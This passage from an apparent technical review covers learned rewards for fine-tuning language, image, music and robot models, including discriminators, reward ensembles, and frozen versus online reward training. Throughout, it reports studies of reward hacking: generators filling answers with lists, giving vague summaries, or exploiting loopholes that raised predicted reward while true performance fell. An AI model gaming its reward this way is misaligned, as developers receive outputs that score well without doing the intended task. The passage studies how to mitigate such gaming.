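|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| New system, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
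| New system, with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity and slightly improved harmony. Over three seeds, diversity on the test songs averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, a gap several times the spread between seeds.

Twelve experienced musicians then played with the imitation-only model, ReaLchords and the new system. The new system had the highest average rating on all three questions and was significantly better than ReaLchords on speed of adaptation and the player's sense of control. But ReaLchords had trained on fewer songs and without a bonus for varied output, and the musicians never tried the new system without its discriminator, so their ratings can't show how much the discriminator contributed.

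The balance between the rewards affected the results. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 and did not increase diversity. Without the rules, the generator produced invalid chord sequences that no real song contains, even though the discriminator was still in use. Giving the discriminator the melody as well reduced diversity to 23.5, perhaps because it could then memorise particular pairs of melody and chords.

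### Images compared with reference images

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Stable Diffusion 3. Its "real" examples are reference images from another image generator, Qwen-Image, which made eight for each prompt.

In one setting, the reward model is PickScore, the general preference model from the sixth section. Mao's team noticed that it gave many good reference images low scores, so they fine-tune its last two vision layers to tell reference images from generated ones. They do this only when the generated images have the higher average score, which they treat as a sign that the generator is gaming the reward model. Since PickScore has already learned from human preferences, the generator never depends on a reward model trained only on its own first few samples.

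In a second setting, the reward depends on whether software can read the requested text in the image. This rule has nothing to retrain, so the team combine it with a fixed measure of similarity to the reference images.

The comparison method, Flow-GRPO, trains the same generator on the original reward alone. The automatic scores hardly differed, at 22.78 and 22.82 on PickScore and 0.91 for both on text accuracy. But human evaluators preferred the new method's images on quality in 70% of comparisons in the PickScore setting, and on aesthetics in 85.3% in the text setting. The 85.3% figure is evidence for using reference images but not for adversarial training, because the method did not update a reward model in the text setting.

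Mao and colleagues say that some bias remains. Images still tend to be lower in quality than the untuned generator's after training on PickScore, and slightly worse aesthetically after training on text accuracy. A fine-tuned generator can therefore beat Flow-GRPO on quality 70% of the time and still produce lower-quality images than it did before fine-tuning.

They then replaced PickScore with DINO, a pretrained vision model, and trained only a small classifier on top of it. This classifier received ten updates per generator step, whereas the music discriminator received at most one every five steps during its first phase. Evaluators preferred the aesthetics of the resulting images to those of the untuned generator's images in 72.4% of comparisons, and the method also improved quality and match to the prompt. The classifier started untrained, so it could have made early errors, but DINO's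 features and the frequent updates may have kept them brief. The team did not measure the classifier's accuracy over the course of training.

### Realistic outputs and preferred ones

A fixed anchor is only as suitable as the examples in it. When Mao's team used anime pictures as references, the generator's images became anime. The team intended this, but the reward would have pushed just as strongly toward anime if a user had wanted photographs.

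*RAPID³* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the original model's own images as the reference. It leaves the image generator unchanged and trains small networks to skip parts of its computation, with rewards from ImageReward and a discriminator. Training with ImageReward alone gave the best ImageReward score but the worst score on HPS, a separate measure of human preference, at 27.7 compared with 28.0 for the discriminator alone and 28.1 for the two together. Staying close to the original suits a method meant only to save time, but it would hold back a generator meant to improve on the original.

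A discriminator can also miss something that matters to the user because its input doesn't include it. Zhu and Wang's later discriminators received the robot's joint positions as input, but no information about the object or the plate. In one test episode, the robot put the object on the plate and then took it off. At that stage of training, the object reached the plate in 68.8% of episodes but was there at the end in only 46.5%. The policy that supplied the real examples had the same fault to a lesser degree, with rates of 93.8% and 77.3%, so even a perfect imitation of it would sometimes have failed to leave the object on the plate.

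## Reward ensembles as a remedy

A generator can exploit any consistent error in a learned reward, whether the reward comes from a discriminator or a model of people's preferences. One widely studied remedy is to train several reward models, known as a reward ensemble, and combine their scores. An output that scores high only because of one member's mistake then receives much less reward. At the start of an online run, though, the members have usually learned from the same few samples, so they may all make the same mistakes.

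### Mean, minimum and penalised mean

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining scores. If k reward models give an output x the scores r₁(x) to r_k(x), the mean is

r̄(x) = (1/k) · Σ r_i(x)

The minimum is

r_min(x) = min over i of r_i(x)

The variance-penalised mean is

r_pen(x) = r̄(x) − λ · (1/k) · Σ [r_i(x) − r̄(x)]²

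where λ sets how much the variance between members lowers the score. The minimum and the penalised mean are pessimistic, because they lower an output's score when the members disagree about it.

Take four invented answers, scored by four reward models, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | True reward | Four scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
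| Overrated by one model | 2 | 8, 2, 2, 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Overrated by all four | 1 | 5, 5, 6, 4 | 5.0 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Unusual and excellent | 6 | 6, 6, 2, 2 | 4.0 | 2 | 2.0 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the ordinary one, even though three of the four models correctly score the second answer at 2. Both pessimistic rules fix this, but they also rank the excellent answer below the ordinary one, because two models underrate the excellent answer. All three rules give the highest score to the worst answer, which every model overrates.

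Taking the minimum has a further complication, because the Bradley–Terry loss lets each reward model add its own constant to every score for a prompt. These constants don't change how the mean ranks the answers, but if one model's constant is very low, that model always supplies the minimum and the others have no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) addresses this by adding a small loss term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

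### Errors that every member shares

How much an ensemble helps depends on how closely its members' errors are correlated. Suppose each member's error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The error of the mean then has variance

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

and the expected variance between the members' scores, which is the disagreement that a pessimistic rule penalises, is

σ² · (1 − ρ) · (k − 1)/k

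Adding members shrinks (1 − ρ)/k but leaves ρ unchanged. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use these formulas to show that disagreement measures only the part of the error that averaging reduces. They also prove that nobody can detect the shared part from the members' scores alone, because the scores would be the same if the true quality of every output differed by exactly the shared error. Detecting it requires information from outside the ensemble, such as new true labels.

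*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result about the tuned generator. If the ensemble members' errors average out, the generator's expected true reward approaches the best achievable value as the number of members, k, grows, with a gap proportional to 1/√k. But if the members share a bias, adding more of them only brings the generator closer to the one that is optimal for their biased average reward.

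Afrin and Shihab estimated that averaging four reward models reduced error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors. At that correlation, averaging even an unlimited number of similar models would reduce error only as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones. The true figures may be somewhat better, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned model, and any mistake by that model looks like an error shared by all four reward models.

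The members of an ensemble are likely to share early-stage bias. In the first section's chatbot example, five reward models trained on the first batch could all learn to score length, and they would then all give a long, inaccurate answer a high score. Giving each member a different random resample of the labels would not help, because no resample can contain the short, accurate answers that the batch lacked.

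An ensemble can still reveal where data is missing if its members extrapolate differently there, as the reward networks in McKinney's gridworld probably did. Reward models built from one pretrained language model are more likely to extrapolate in the same way.

### The founding experiments used fixed reward models

Coste's team tested ensembles in a simulation with a 1.4-billion-parameter generator and the 7-billion-parameter gold model that Wolf's team later used. In the main experiments, the team trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on the same labels for answers to 46,000 instructions. The models differed only in the random starting weights of their output layers and the order of their training data. In some runs, the team reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

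The first test picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers to each instruction, without training the generator. Ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores led to overoptimisation, but the two pessimistic rules did not.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent during fine-tuning with PPO. The pessimistic rules reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold score. Most of the benefit came from the first four or five ensemble members.

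Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between members during PPO. With clean labels, it almost tripled when the generator trained on the mean, which suggests that the generator was finding outputs that only some members overrated. With noisy labels, it rose about 2.5-fold under the mean and by only about 20% under the penalised mean. The penalty kept the variance low, as intended, but low variance doesn't show that the members' shared errors stayed small.

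Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and tested a way to make ensemble members more diverse. They pretrained the language model T5 five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times on the preference data. Some ensembles combined models from different pretraining runs, while others combined models from a single run that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

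The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out preferences, but they diverged on other outputs. Two models from different pretraining runs chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time, on both summaries and chat. Their disagreement grew as the generator trained. On Reddit summaries, the best answers chosen by the largest reward models beat the untuned generator's at these rates, according to a still larger reward model:

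| Reward used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Different pretraining also gave better results after PPO, except when the team trained for factual accuracy, where the two kinds of ensemble hardly differed.

Even these ensembles did not stop reward hacking. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected chat answers contained lists. After PPO, about half of the answers contained lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members alone. Summaries doubled in length, but when the goal was factual accuracy, they became short and no longer included numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Eisenstein's team suggest that ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from their training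 data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Coste's team favoured the pessimistic rules, whereas Eisenstein's found that the mean usually did as well as any rule and that the minimum was generally worse. The size of the reward models may explain part of the disagreement, because the pessimistic rules did slightly better than the mean with Eisenstein's smaller models, and Coste's models were even smaller.

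Afrin and Shihab later compared six rules for combining the scores of five reward models. They used each rule to choose among 32 answers that a small generator gave to each school mathematics problem. No rule clearly beat the mean. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the test problems, but the answer with the highest mean score was correct for only 10%. The answer with the highest minimum score was correct for 10.8%, a difference of one problem in 120.

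All these experiments trained the reward models before the run and then kept them fixed, so any errors from the first samples stayed until the end. Coste's team left open whether ensembles would help as much if developers retrained the reward models on new feedback.

### Combining reward models from successive rounds

An experiment by Wolf and colleagues, which retrained the reward model in each of four rounds, partly answers that question. Its ensembles contained one reward model from each round so far, rather than several trained in the same round. Averaging their scores did not significantly improve on using the newest model alone. But when the team increased the reward models from 70 million to 160 million parameters, using the mean or minimum score improved more than any other option, and by round four both performed nearly as well as pooling the labels.

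Wolf's team point out that the reward models in their ensemble were trained on answers from very different generators, unlike those in earlier ensembles. This should make the models' errors more varied, but it also means that some of the models are out of date. The first round also has only one reward model, so the design offers no protection when early-stage bias first affects the generator.

In later rounds, an ensemble of this kind can preserve the first reward model's errors. In the second section's three-output example, the first reward model scored the best output, C, at 0 instead of 1.0. Suppose the next three reward models score C correctly, perhaps because they learned from labels on similar outputs. In round four, the ensemble's minimum score for C is still 0, so C makes up 0.008% of the tuned generator's output. Using the mean score, 0.75, raises that share to 13%, and using only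 the newest reward model raises it to 64.5%. The minimum would work well if the first reward model had instead overrated A at 0.9, because a single later model with the correct score of 0.5 would cancel the error.

A better test of ensembles in online training would be to train several members in every round, including the first, and retrain all of them on the pooled labels. Wolf's team did not run this test.

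### Members that all missed the same fault

In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) tried an ensemble as a warning system. The generator was a 3-billion-parameter language model that carried out household tasks in a text game, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. From 10,000 recorded attempts, its reward model learned to predict how likely each action was to lead to success. Choudhury retrained the reward model in rounds but kept it fixed within each round.

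In one run with a single reward model, the success rate began to fall after 400 training steps and dropped from 82% to 70%, while the reward model's score kept rising. Choudhury then trained several reward models on separate parts of the data, hoping to detect this decline without measuring success directly. All their scores rose during training.

Training the members on separate data should make their random errors more independent. But if the same generator made all the attempts, every part of the data would lack the same kinds of behaviour. Choudhury gives no figures for this test and does not report whether the gap between the members' scores widened. A widening gap could have been a warning even if every score rose. The decline came after a long improvement, so it looks like overoptimisation rather than early-stage bias.

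Rewards built in different ways can have the same weakness. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on a human-preference model, on an object detector and on both together. They fixed the rewards in advance, so none of the rewards' errors came from training on the run's own samples. The preference model alone led to oversaturated colours, and the detector alone led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Combining them gave steadier results, but colours were still oversaturated. Under every reward, the generator also produced structural faults such as duplicated limbs and warped tennis rackets.

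The team then collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such a fault. Eight existing reward models picked the better image between 39% and 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hong's team therefore built a new reward for this fault by using a small set of labelled images to refine the instructions given to a vision-language model. The next table gives realism scores on a standard set of prompts.

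| Training reward | Realism |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.355 |
| Object detector | 0.410 |
| Preference model | 0.452 |
| Both | 0.481 |
| Preference model and fault detector | 0.576 |
| All three | 0.577 |

Adding the fault detector to the preference model lowered the aesthetic score but improved realism about four times as much as adding the object detector did. An additional reward can be more useful when it provides information that the existing reward lacks.

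### When to be pessimistic and when to be optimistic

Fine-tuning favours outputs that a reward model overrates. Pessimism lowers the scores of uncertain outputs, which reduces the incentive to exploit such errors, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends pessimism from a few reward models to every plausible reward that correlates well enough with the true one.

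In an online run, however, underestimates tend to outlast overestimates, and pessimism makes them worse.

In the three-output example, suppose four reward models agree about A and B, but two score C correctly at 1.0 and two underrate it at 0.2. With β = 0.1, the next 1,000 samples would contain C about this many times:

| Score used | Expected samples of C |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.6 |
| Mean | 32 |
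| Maximum | 645 |

SEIKO used the maximum, an optimistic rule, in one version of its bonus. With the mean or the maximum, labellers would soon see C and correct the two low scores, but with the minimum they would probably never see it.

If one member also overrates A at 0.9, taking the optimistic maximum makes A dominate the next batch, as it did in the second section. Taking the minimum would discard the mistaken 0.9. But with the maximum, C still appears about 81 times in 1,000 samples, so the new labels can correct both errors.

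The better rule therefore depends on whether true labels will keep arriving after the generator changes and on how much harm a bad output could do. Pessimism suits a reward model that will get no more true labels, such as one fixed before the run or one used in the last round before release. It also suits tasks in which trying a bad output could hurt someone. Optimism suits early rounds in which true labels will keep arriving and a bad output wastes only a query, as with candidate molecules that a laboratory will test anyway. A developer could switch from optimism to pessimism during a run, but none of these teams tested this.

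Neither rule helps with an output that every member underrates by the same amount, since there is no disagreement to reward or penalise. Disagreement can also be a poor guide to error. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and using the ensemble to decide what to label worked no better than choosing at random. The ensemble's members were language reward models built on a shared pretrained model, probably the kind most developers would use.

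### Costs and weight averaging

An ensemble of five reward models has to score every output five times, and in online training all five have to be trained on each new batch of labels. Pretraining a separate model for each member takes far more compute, although developers could reuse the 15 pretrained T5 models that Eisenstein's team released. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less compute because the members share most of their weights. Some have one network with several output layers, and others give each member its own small adapter. Adapters worked better against reward hacking in an earlier comparison that it cites. Sharing more weights may reduce the benefit of an ensemble, because the members are then likely to make more similar errors.

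Weight averaging removes the extra scoring cost. Ramé and colleagues introduced it for reward models in 2024. Developers train several reward models from the same pretrained checkpoint, average each weight across them, and use the single network that results:

φ = (1/k) · Σ φ_i

where φ_i is the full set of weights of reward model i. Training still costs as much as for an ensemble, but the averaged model needs only one model's memory and scores each output once. *Robust Optimization* describes the method as smoothing out errors particular to individual models. It has no obvious way to remove an error that all of them learned from the same first batch.

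Averaging the weights also removes the disagreement between members, so the averaged model alone can't provide a pessimistic penalty or an optimistic bonus. Averaging generally requires members to start from the same checkpoint, so developers generally can't combine it with the different pretraining runs that helped in Eisenstein's experiments.

Wolf's team report that weight averaging had beaten ensembles in earlier work, but in their own experiment the two differed noticeably only at moderate KL. They conclude that the choice between ways of combining reward models should depend on how much computation each requires. With the smaller reward models, pooling the labels worked better than either method, and it needs only one score per output. The extra computation is in training the reward model, which takes four times as long in round four as in round one.

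## Training the reward model before the generator

The members of a reward ensemble can all learn the same error from a small first batch of labels. The simplest way to avoid this is to train the reward model offline on a large batch first, so that the generator never trains on scores from a half-trained reward model.

Training the reward model first removes errors that come from having too few samples. In the second section's three-output example, the best output, C, made up 2% of the untuned generator's samples. A first batch of 50 samples would contain no C about 36% of the time, but a batch of 500 would almost always contain some.

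Other outputs are too rare to appear in any batch of practical size. Suppose the untuned generator produces a certain trick answer once in 100,000 samples, and the reward model, which was never trained on an example of it, scores it one point above everything else. With β = 0.1, fine-tuning raises the trick answer from 0.001% to about 18% of the generator's output. New labels would soon correct the score, but a frozen reward model keeps rewarding the trick.

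### Agents that exploited frozen reward models

Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their labels at the beginning of training. These runs produced the endless Pong rallies described in the first section. An untrained agent rarely wins a point at Pong, so the labelled clips probably contained few examples of scoring. The team concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. It had learned from thousands of labels, so the problem was probably the source of the samples rather than their number.

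Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested frozen reward models under more favorable conditions. They first trained agents and reward models together on nine games, with 500 labels at the start and 6,300 more during the run. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch, a setup much like the relearning test in the third section.

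The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, because they found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. With online labels, the score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, but Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model.

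The result is also evidence against lasting harm from early reward errors. If the first reward models had permanently damaged the online agents, a new agent trained from the start on the finished, frozen reward model should sometimes have beaten them. The evidence is limited because loopholes in that reward model could have hidden the benefit of starting with it. The online agents had also imitated human players before the first labels arrived, so their early samples were better than a random policy's.

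Ibarz's team also found a way to improve the first batch without requesting more labels. They paired each early clip of the agent with a clip of a human player and automatically labelled the human's clip as better, which added two labels for every one they had requested. In Private Eye, learning from preferences seriously harmed the agent's performance unless they included these pairs. The pairs also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, where good behaviour is hard to find by exploring, but they hurt in Breakout, where the human players had missed the best strategy. The contents of the first batch could therefore affect the agent's final score, though the pairs also increased the total number of labels.

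### Summaries and simple styles

The first large comparison of online and offline reward training on language models gave a more mixed result. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on four tasks. For each label, a person chose the best of four outputs.

The table shows how often people preferred the generator trained online to one trained offline with the same number of labels.

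| Task | Labels | Online preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a story cheerfully | 5,000 | 50% |
| Continue a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summarise a Reddit post | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summarise a news article | 60,000 | 65% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts, which doesn't match its detailed results.)

For the two style tasks, 5,000 offline labels worked about as well as 20,000. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style needs little data because a pretrained language model can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples. The generators also had few opportunities to exploit errors in the reward model, because they wrote only 24 tokens at a time and the team adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence from the original model at 10 for cheerfulness and 6 for description.

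Online training's advantage on summaries is less certain than it looks, because training runs vary and the team could not afford to repeat them with human labellers. On Reddit posts, a generator trained online with 30,000 labels beat one trained with 60,000 in 60% of comparisons, nearly as large a gap as between online and offline training. An automatic measure of overlap with human-written summaries favoured online training by 3 points on news articles but only 0.1 on Reddit posts, and the team warn that the 3-point gap may be mostly noise. Still, people preferred the online generator on both datasets, and the offline generator's summaries of Reddit posts were often inaccurate.

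Another problem was that the labels favoured copying. The online generators learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made their summaries accurate and easy to check. Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones in 96% of cases on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. Ziegler's team had wanted better summaries, and they think some labellers were simply checking for copying. Online labels can correct a reward model's errors about what labellers prefer, but they can't fix a mismatch between those preferences and the developer's aims.

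In 2026, Asghari and colleagues found a clearer advantage for online training. Their best attempt at updating a generator online without a reward model did somewhat better than offline RLHF, and their method of interleaving reward-model and generator updates did better still.

### An online schedule that favours early samples

Ziegler and colleagues did not spread their online labels evenly over the run. Before the generator's nth training sample, they required this many labels:

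l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · [1 − (1 − n/T)²]

Here N₀ is the number of labels collected before fine-tuning, N is the final total, and T is the length of the run (2 million samples). Halfway through, n/T is 0.5, so the bracket equals 1 − 0.25, and the team has already collected 75% of the labels beyond the initial batch.

| Share of the run completed | Share of later labels collected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19% |
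| 25% | 44% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 94% |

The labelling rate starts at twice its average and falls steadily to zero. Labels collected during the run are therefore for samples generated, on average, a third of the way through, and the initial batch shifts the balance further towards early samples. The team retrained the reward model from scratch 19 times during the run, each time with one pass over all the labels so far. They spaced these retrainings evenly by number of labels, so about three quarters of them also fell in the first half of the run.

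A schedule like this is a sensible precaution against early-stage bias, because it gives the reward model most of its data before the generator has changed much. But the reward model gets few labels late in the run, when the generator is most likely to be exploiting it. Ziegler's comparison may therefore understate the value of late labels.

The team also found continuous labelling hard to run. A bug in any part of the system stopped everything, and by the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model had already trained on some of that person's labels. They recommended working in rounds instead, with pauses that give developers time to remove bad labels before they affect the generator.

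### Pretraining the reward model, then adapting it

Developers can also combine the two approaches by training the reward model thoroughly in advance and then updating it during fine-tuning. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024) does this for image generators that need only one or two denoising steps. Policy-gradient methods work poorly on such generators, partly because the last step has no randomness. The paper's method, LaSRO, trains a surrogate reward whose gradient shows directly how to change an image to raise its score.

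The surrogate works in the generator's latent space, the compressed form in which a diffusion model builds an image before a decoder turns it into pixels. It combines the encoder of a pretrained diffusion model with a small scoring network. Training has two stages:

1. In the pretraining stage, the untuned generator produces images and the true reward ranks them. The surrogate learns from pairs of better and worse images with the Bradley–Terry loss. The generator does not change.
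2. In the fine-tuning stage, the generator trains against the surrogate for a few steps, then the surrogate trains on pairs of images the generator has just produced, and the two keep alternating.

When the true reward was ImageReward, the human-preference model used in earlier sections, pretraining took 30,000 steps. The two networks then alternated single training steps. For two other rewards, which measured how well images matched their prompts, Jia and colleagues started from the ImageReward surrogate and needed only 2,000 and 10,000 more pretraining steps. Laboratories with few measurements might similarly pretrain on a related property that is easy to compute.

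The tuned generator's two-step images scored 0.998 on ImageReward, up from 0.781, while the best competing method reached 0.836. LaSRO did better than training directly on ImageReward's gradient, so the surrogate's errors did no obvious harm.

The surrogate learned mostly during pretraining. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was about 330 times lower during fine-tuning than during pretraining. If learning rate times number of steps roughly measures how far the weights can move, 5,000 steps of adaptation allowed about 1/2,000 as much movement as pretraining. Limiting movement this way protects the surrogate from overfitting a few new images, but it would also make serious pretraining errors slow to correct.

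Jia's team tested a version that never adapts the surrogate reward model, and they present the result, shown only in a chart, as support for adapting it. They did not test a version without pretraining, so the experiments offer some evidence that a pretrained reward model benefits from new samples, but none on how much harm an untrained one would have done.

### Starting without a trained surrogate

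*TDM-R1* trains the same kind of fast image generator without a separate pretraining stage for the surrogate. At every iteration, the generator makes a group of 24 images, an automatic check supplies their true rewards, the surrogate trains on the images and rewards, and then the generator trains against the updated surrogate. Because the surrogate updates first, the generator never trains on scores from a surrogate with no training on true rewards.

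The surrogate is itself a diffusion model. Up to a constant for each prompt, its score for an image x is

β · E[ln(p_φ(x) / p_ref(x))]

where p_φ is the diffusion model that is learning from the rewards, p_ref is a reference model, and the average is over noisy versions of the image. If the two models start as copies of each other, every image for a prompt initially gets the same score. An untrained surrogate of this kind doesn't push the generator in an arbitrary direction, unlike the randomly initialised reward networks in Verma and Kambhampati's gridworld.

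The reference model then follows the learning model slowly. If φ is the learning model's weights and φ̄ is the reference's, each step sets

φ̄ ← μ · φ̄ + (1 − μ) · φ

with μ slightly below 1. *TDM-R1* contrasts this with copying the learning model into the reference at fixed intervals. Suppose noise in one batch distorts the learning model and the next batch undoes the damage. If a copy happens to fall between the two, the reference keeps the whole distortion until the next copy, and every score in the meantime is wrong in the opposite direction. With averaging at, say, μ = 0.99, only 1% of the distortion enters the reference, and that fades as well.

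Averaging also affects how long an early error lasts. The score depends on the gap between φ and φ̄, and by the formula above, each past update's contribution to this gap shrinks by a factor of μ at every step. At μ = 0.99, less than 1% of it remains after 500 steps. An early mistake therefore drops out of the scores unless new images reinforce it, but the generator keeps whatever it has already learned from the mistake. What the surrogate has learned correctly fades in the same way, so it has to keep relearning it.

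The method raised a four-step generator's score on GenEval from 61% to 92%. GenEval tests whether images contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The slower model from which the generator was derived needs 80 network evaluations per image and scored 63%. GenEval was also the training reward, but measures of image quality not used in training stayed level or improved.

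In ablations on the task of drawing legible text, replacing the averaged reference with a fixed one gave worse and less stable results. However, nobody compared averaging with periodic copying, so there is no direct evidence that averaging helps by keeping out noise from single steps.

In the other ablation, the generator trained against a frozen surrogate that had already been through a full run. Reward rose more slowly and ended lower than with the surrogate trained from the first iteration. Starting without a trained surrogate therefore did no visible harm, probably because the automatic check could label every image. The comparison is somewhat unfair to offline training, since the frozen surrogate had learned from a slower generator's images and was no longer training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, in which the reward model keeps training but only on a fixed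 set of preferences.

### When a more accurate reward model is a worse teacher

A developer who trains the reward model in advance has to decide when it is good enough to use. The usual test is its accuracy on held-out comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows how unreliable this test can be.

They trained language models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters to judge pairs of short stories. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned in writing first. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes supplied the true reward. They then froze each judge and used it to train a story generator with online DPO, in which the judge compares new pairs of the generator's stories.

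The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judges produced the better generator. The generators' best ratings differed by 126 Elo points on average, which on the usual scale means the better one would win about two thirds of comparisons.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training a judge. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better generator. In another comparison, the generator trained with a fully trained reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo points, then fell to 501 by step 460. By then, a generator trained with the same model before it had learned to judge stories was slightly ahead, at 542. Training the judge first made the early part of the run much more successful but did not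 prevent overoptimisation later.

The ranking of the two kinds of judge may not hold for human readers. The 32-billion-parameter judge was a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may have shared the smaller judges' biases. When a different model compared the best stories, it chose those from the verdict-only side in just 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of those stories opened with the same line. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so Raychev and colleagues don't attribute the difference in results to the written reasoning itself.

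The judges had learned from about 20,000 pairs of human stories and no stories from the generator, so none of this was early-stage bias. The finding matters for offline training because a fixed test contains few of the outputs that fine-tuning will make common. A developer could learn more by fine-tuning a trial generator for a few hundred steps, collecting true labels on its new outputs, and checking whether the reward model still agrees with them. The developer can then discard the trial generator.

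### Choosing when to train the reward model

Whether to train the reward model in advance or online depends mainly on how much the generator has to change and how quickly developers can get true labels. If the task is simple and a KL penalty keeps the generator close to its starting point, as in Ziegler's style tasks, a reward model trained in advance is probably enough. It is also the safer choice when developers cannot check new labels before using them. A fixed reward model can outperform a careless online method, as it did in the SEIKO experiments. But the labels it is trained on have to record the right preference, as HERO's comparison with PickScore showed.

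Training the generator and the surrogate together from the first step makes sense when true labels are automatic and easy to obtain, as in *TDM-R1*, because the surrogate can learn from every image before the generator has changed much. It also helps if the surrogate starts by giving every image the same score rather than random scores. This approach would be much riskier with only a few dozen human judgements or laboratory measurements, because the generator could stop producing good outputs before anyone had labelled them.

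Most projects fall between these cases because their generators change a lot during fine-tuning and their labels cost money. The best-supported approach for these projects is to train the reward model on a substantial first batch, then keep adding labels on the generator's new outputs. Ye and Benton's recommendation of 1,000 to 10,000 samples or more is a reasonable starting point for language-model graders, though other reward models may need more or fewer. Developers should save part of the label budget for the second half of the run, because Ziegler's schedule leaves that half only a quarter of the labels collected after the first batch.

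The best way to divide a fixed number of labels between the first batch and later ones is unknown. Neither LaSRO nor *TDM-R1* compared training with and without pretraining, since LaSRO always used it and *TDM-R1* never did. The eighth section's test of discriminators without a warm-up comes closer, but it also changed the total amount of training. A useful experiment would keep the number of labels and training steps constant and vary only the share of labels collected before the generator starts to train.
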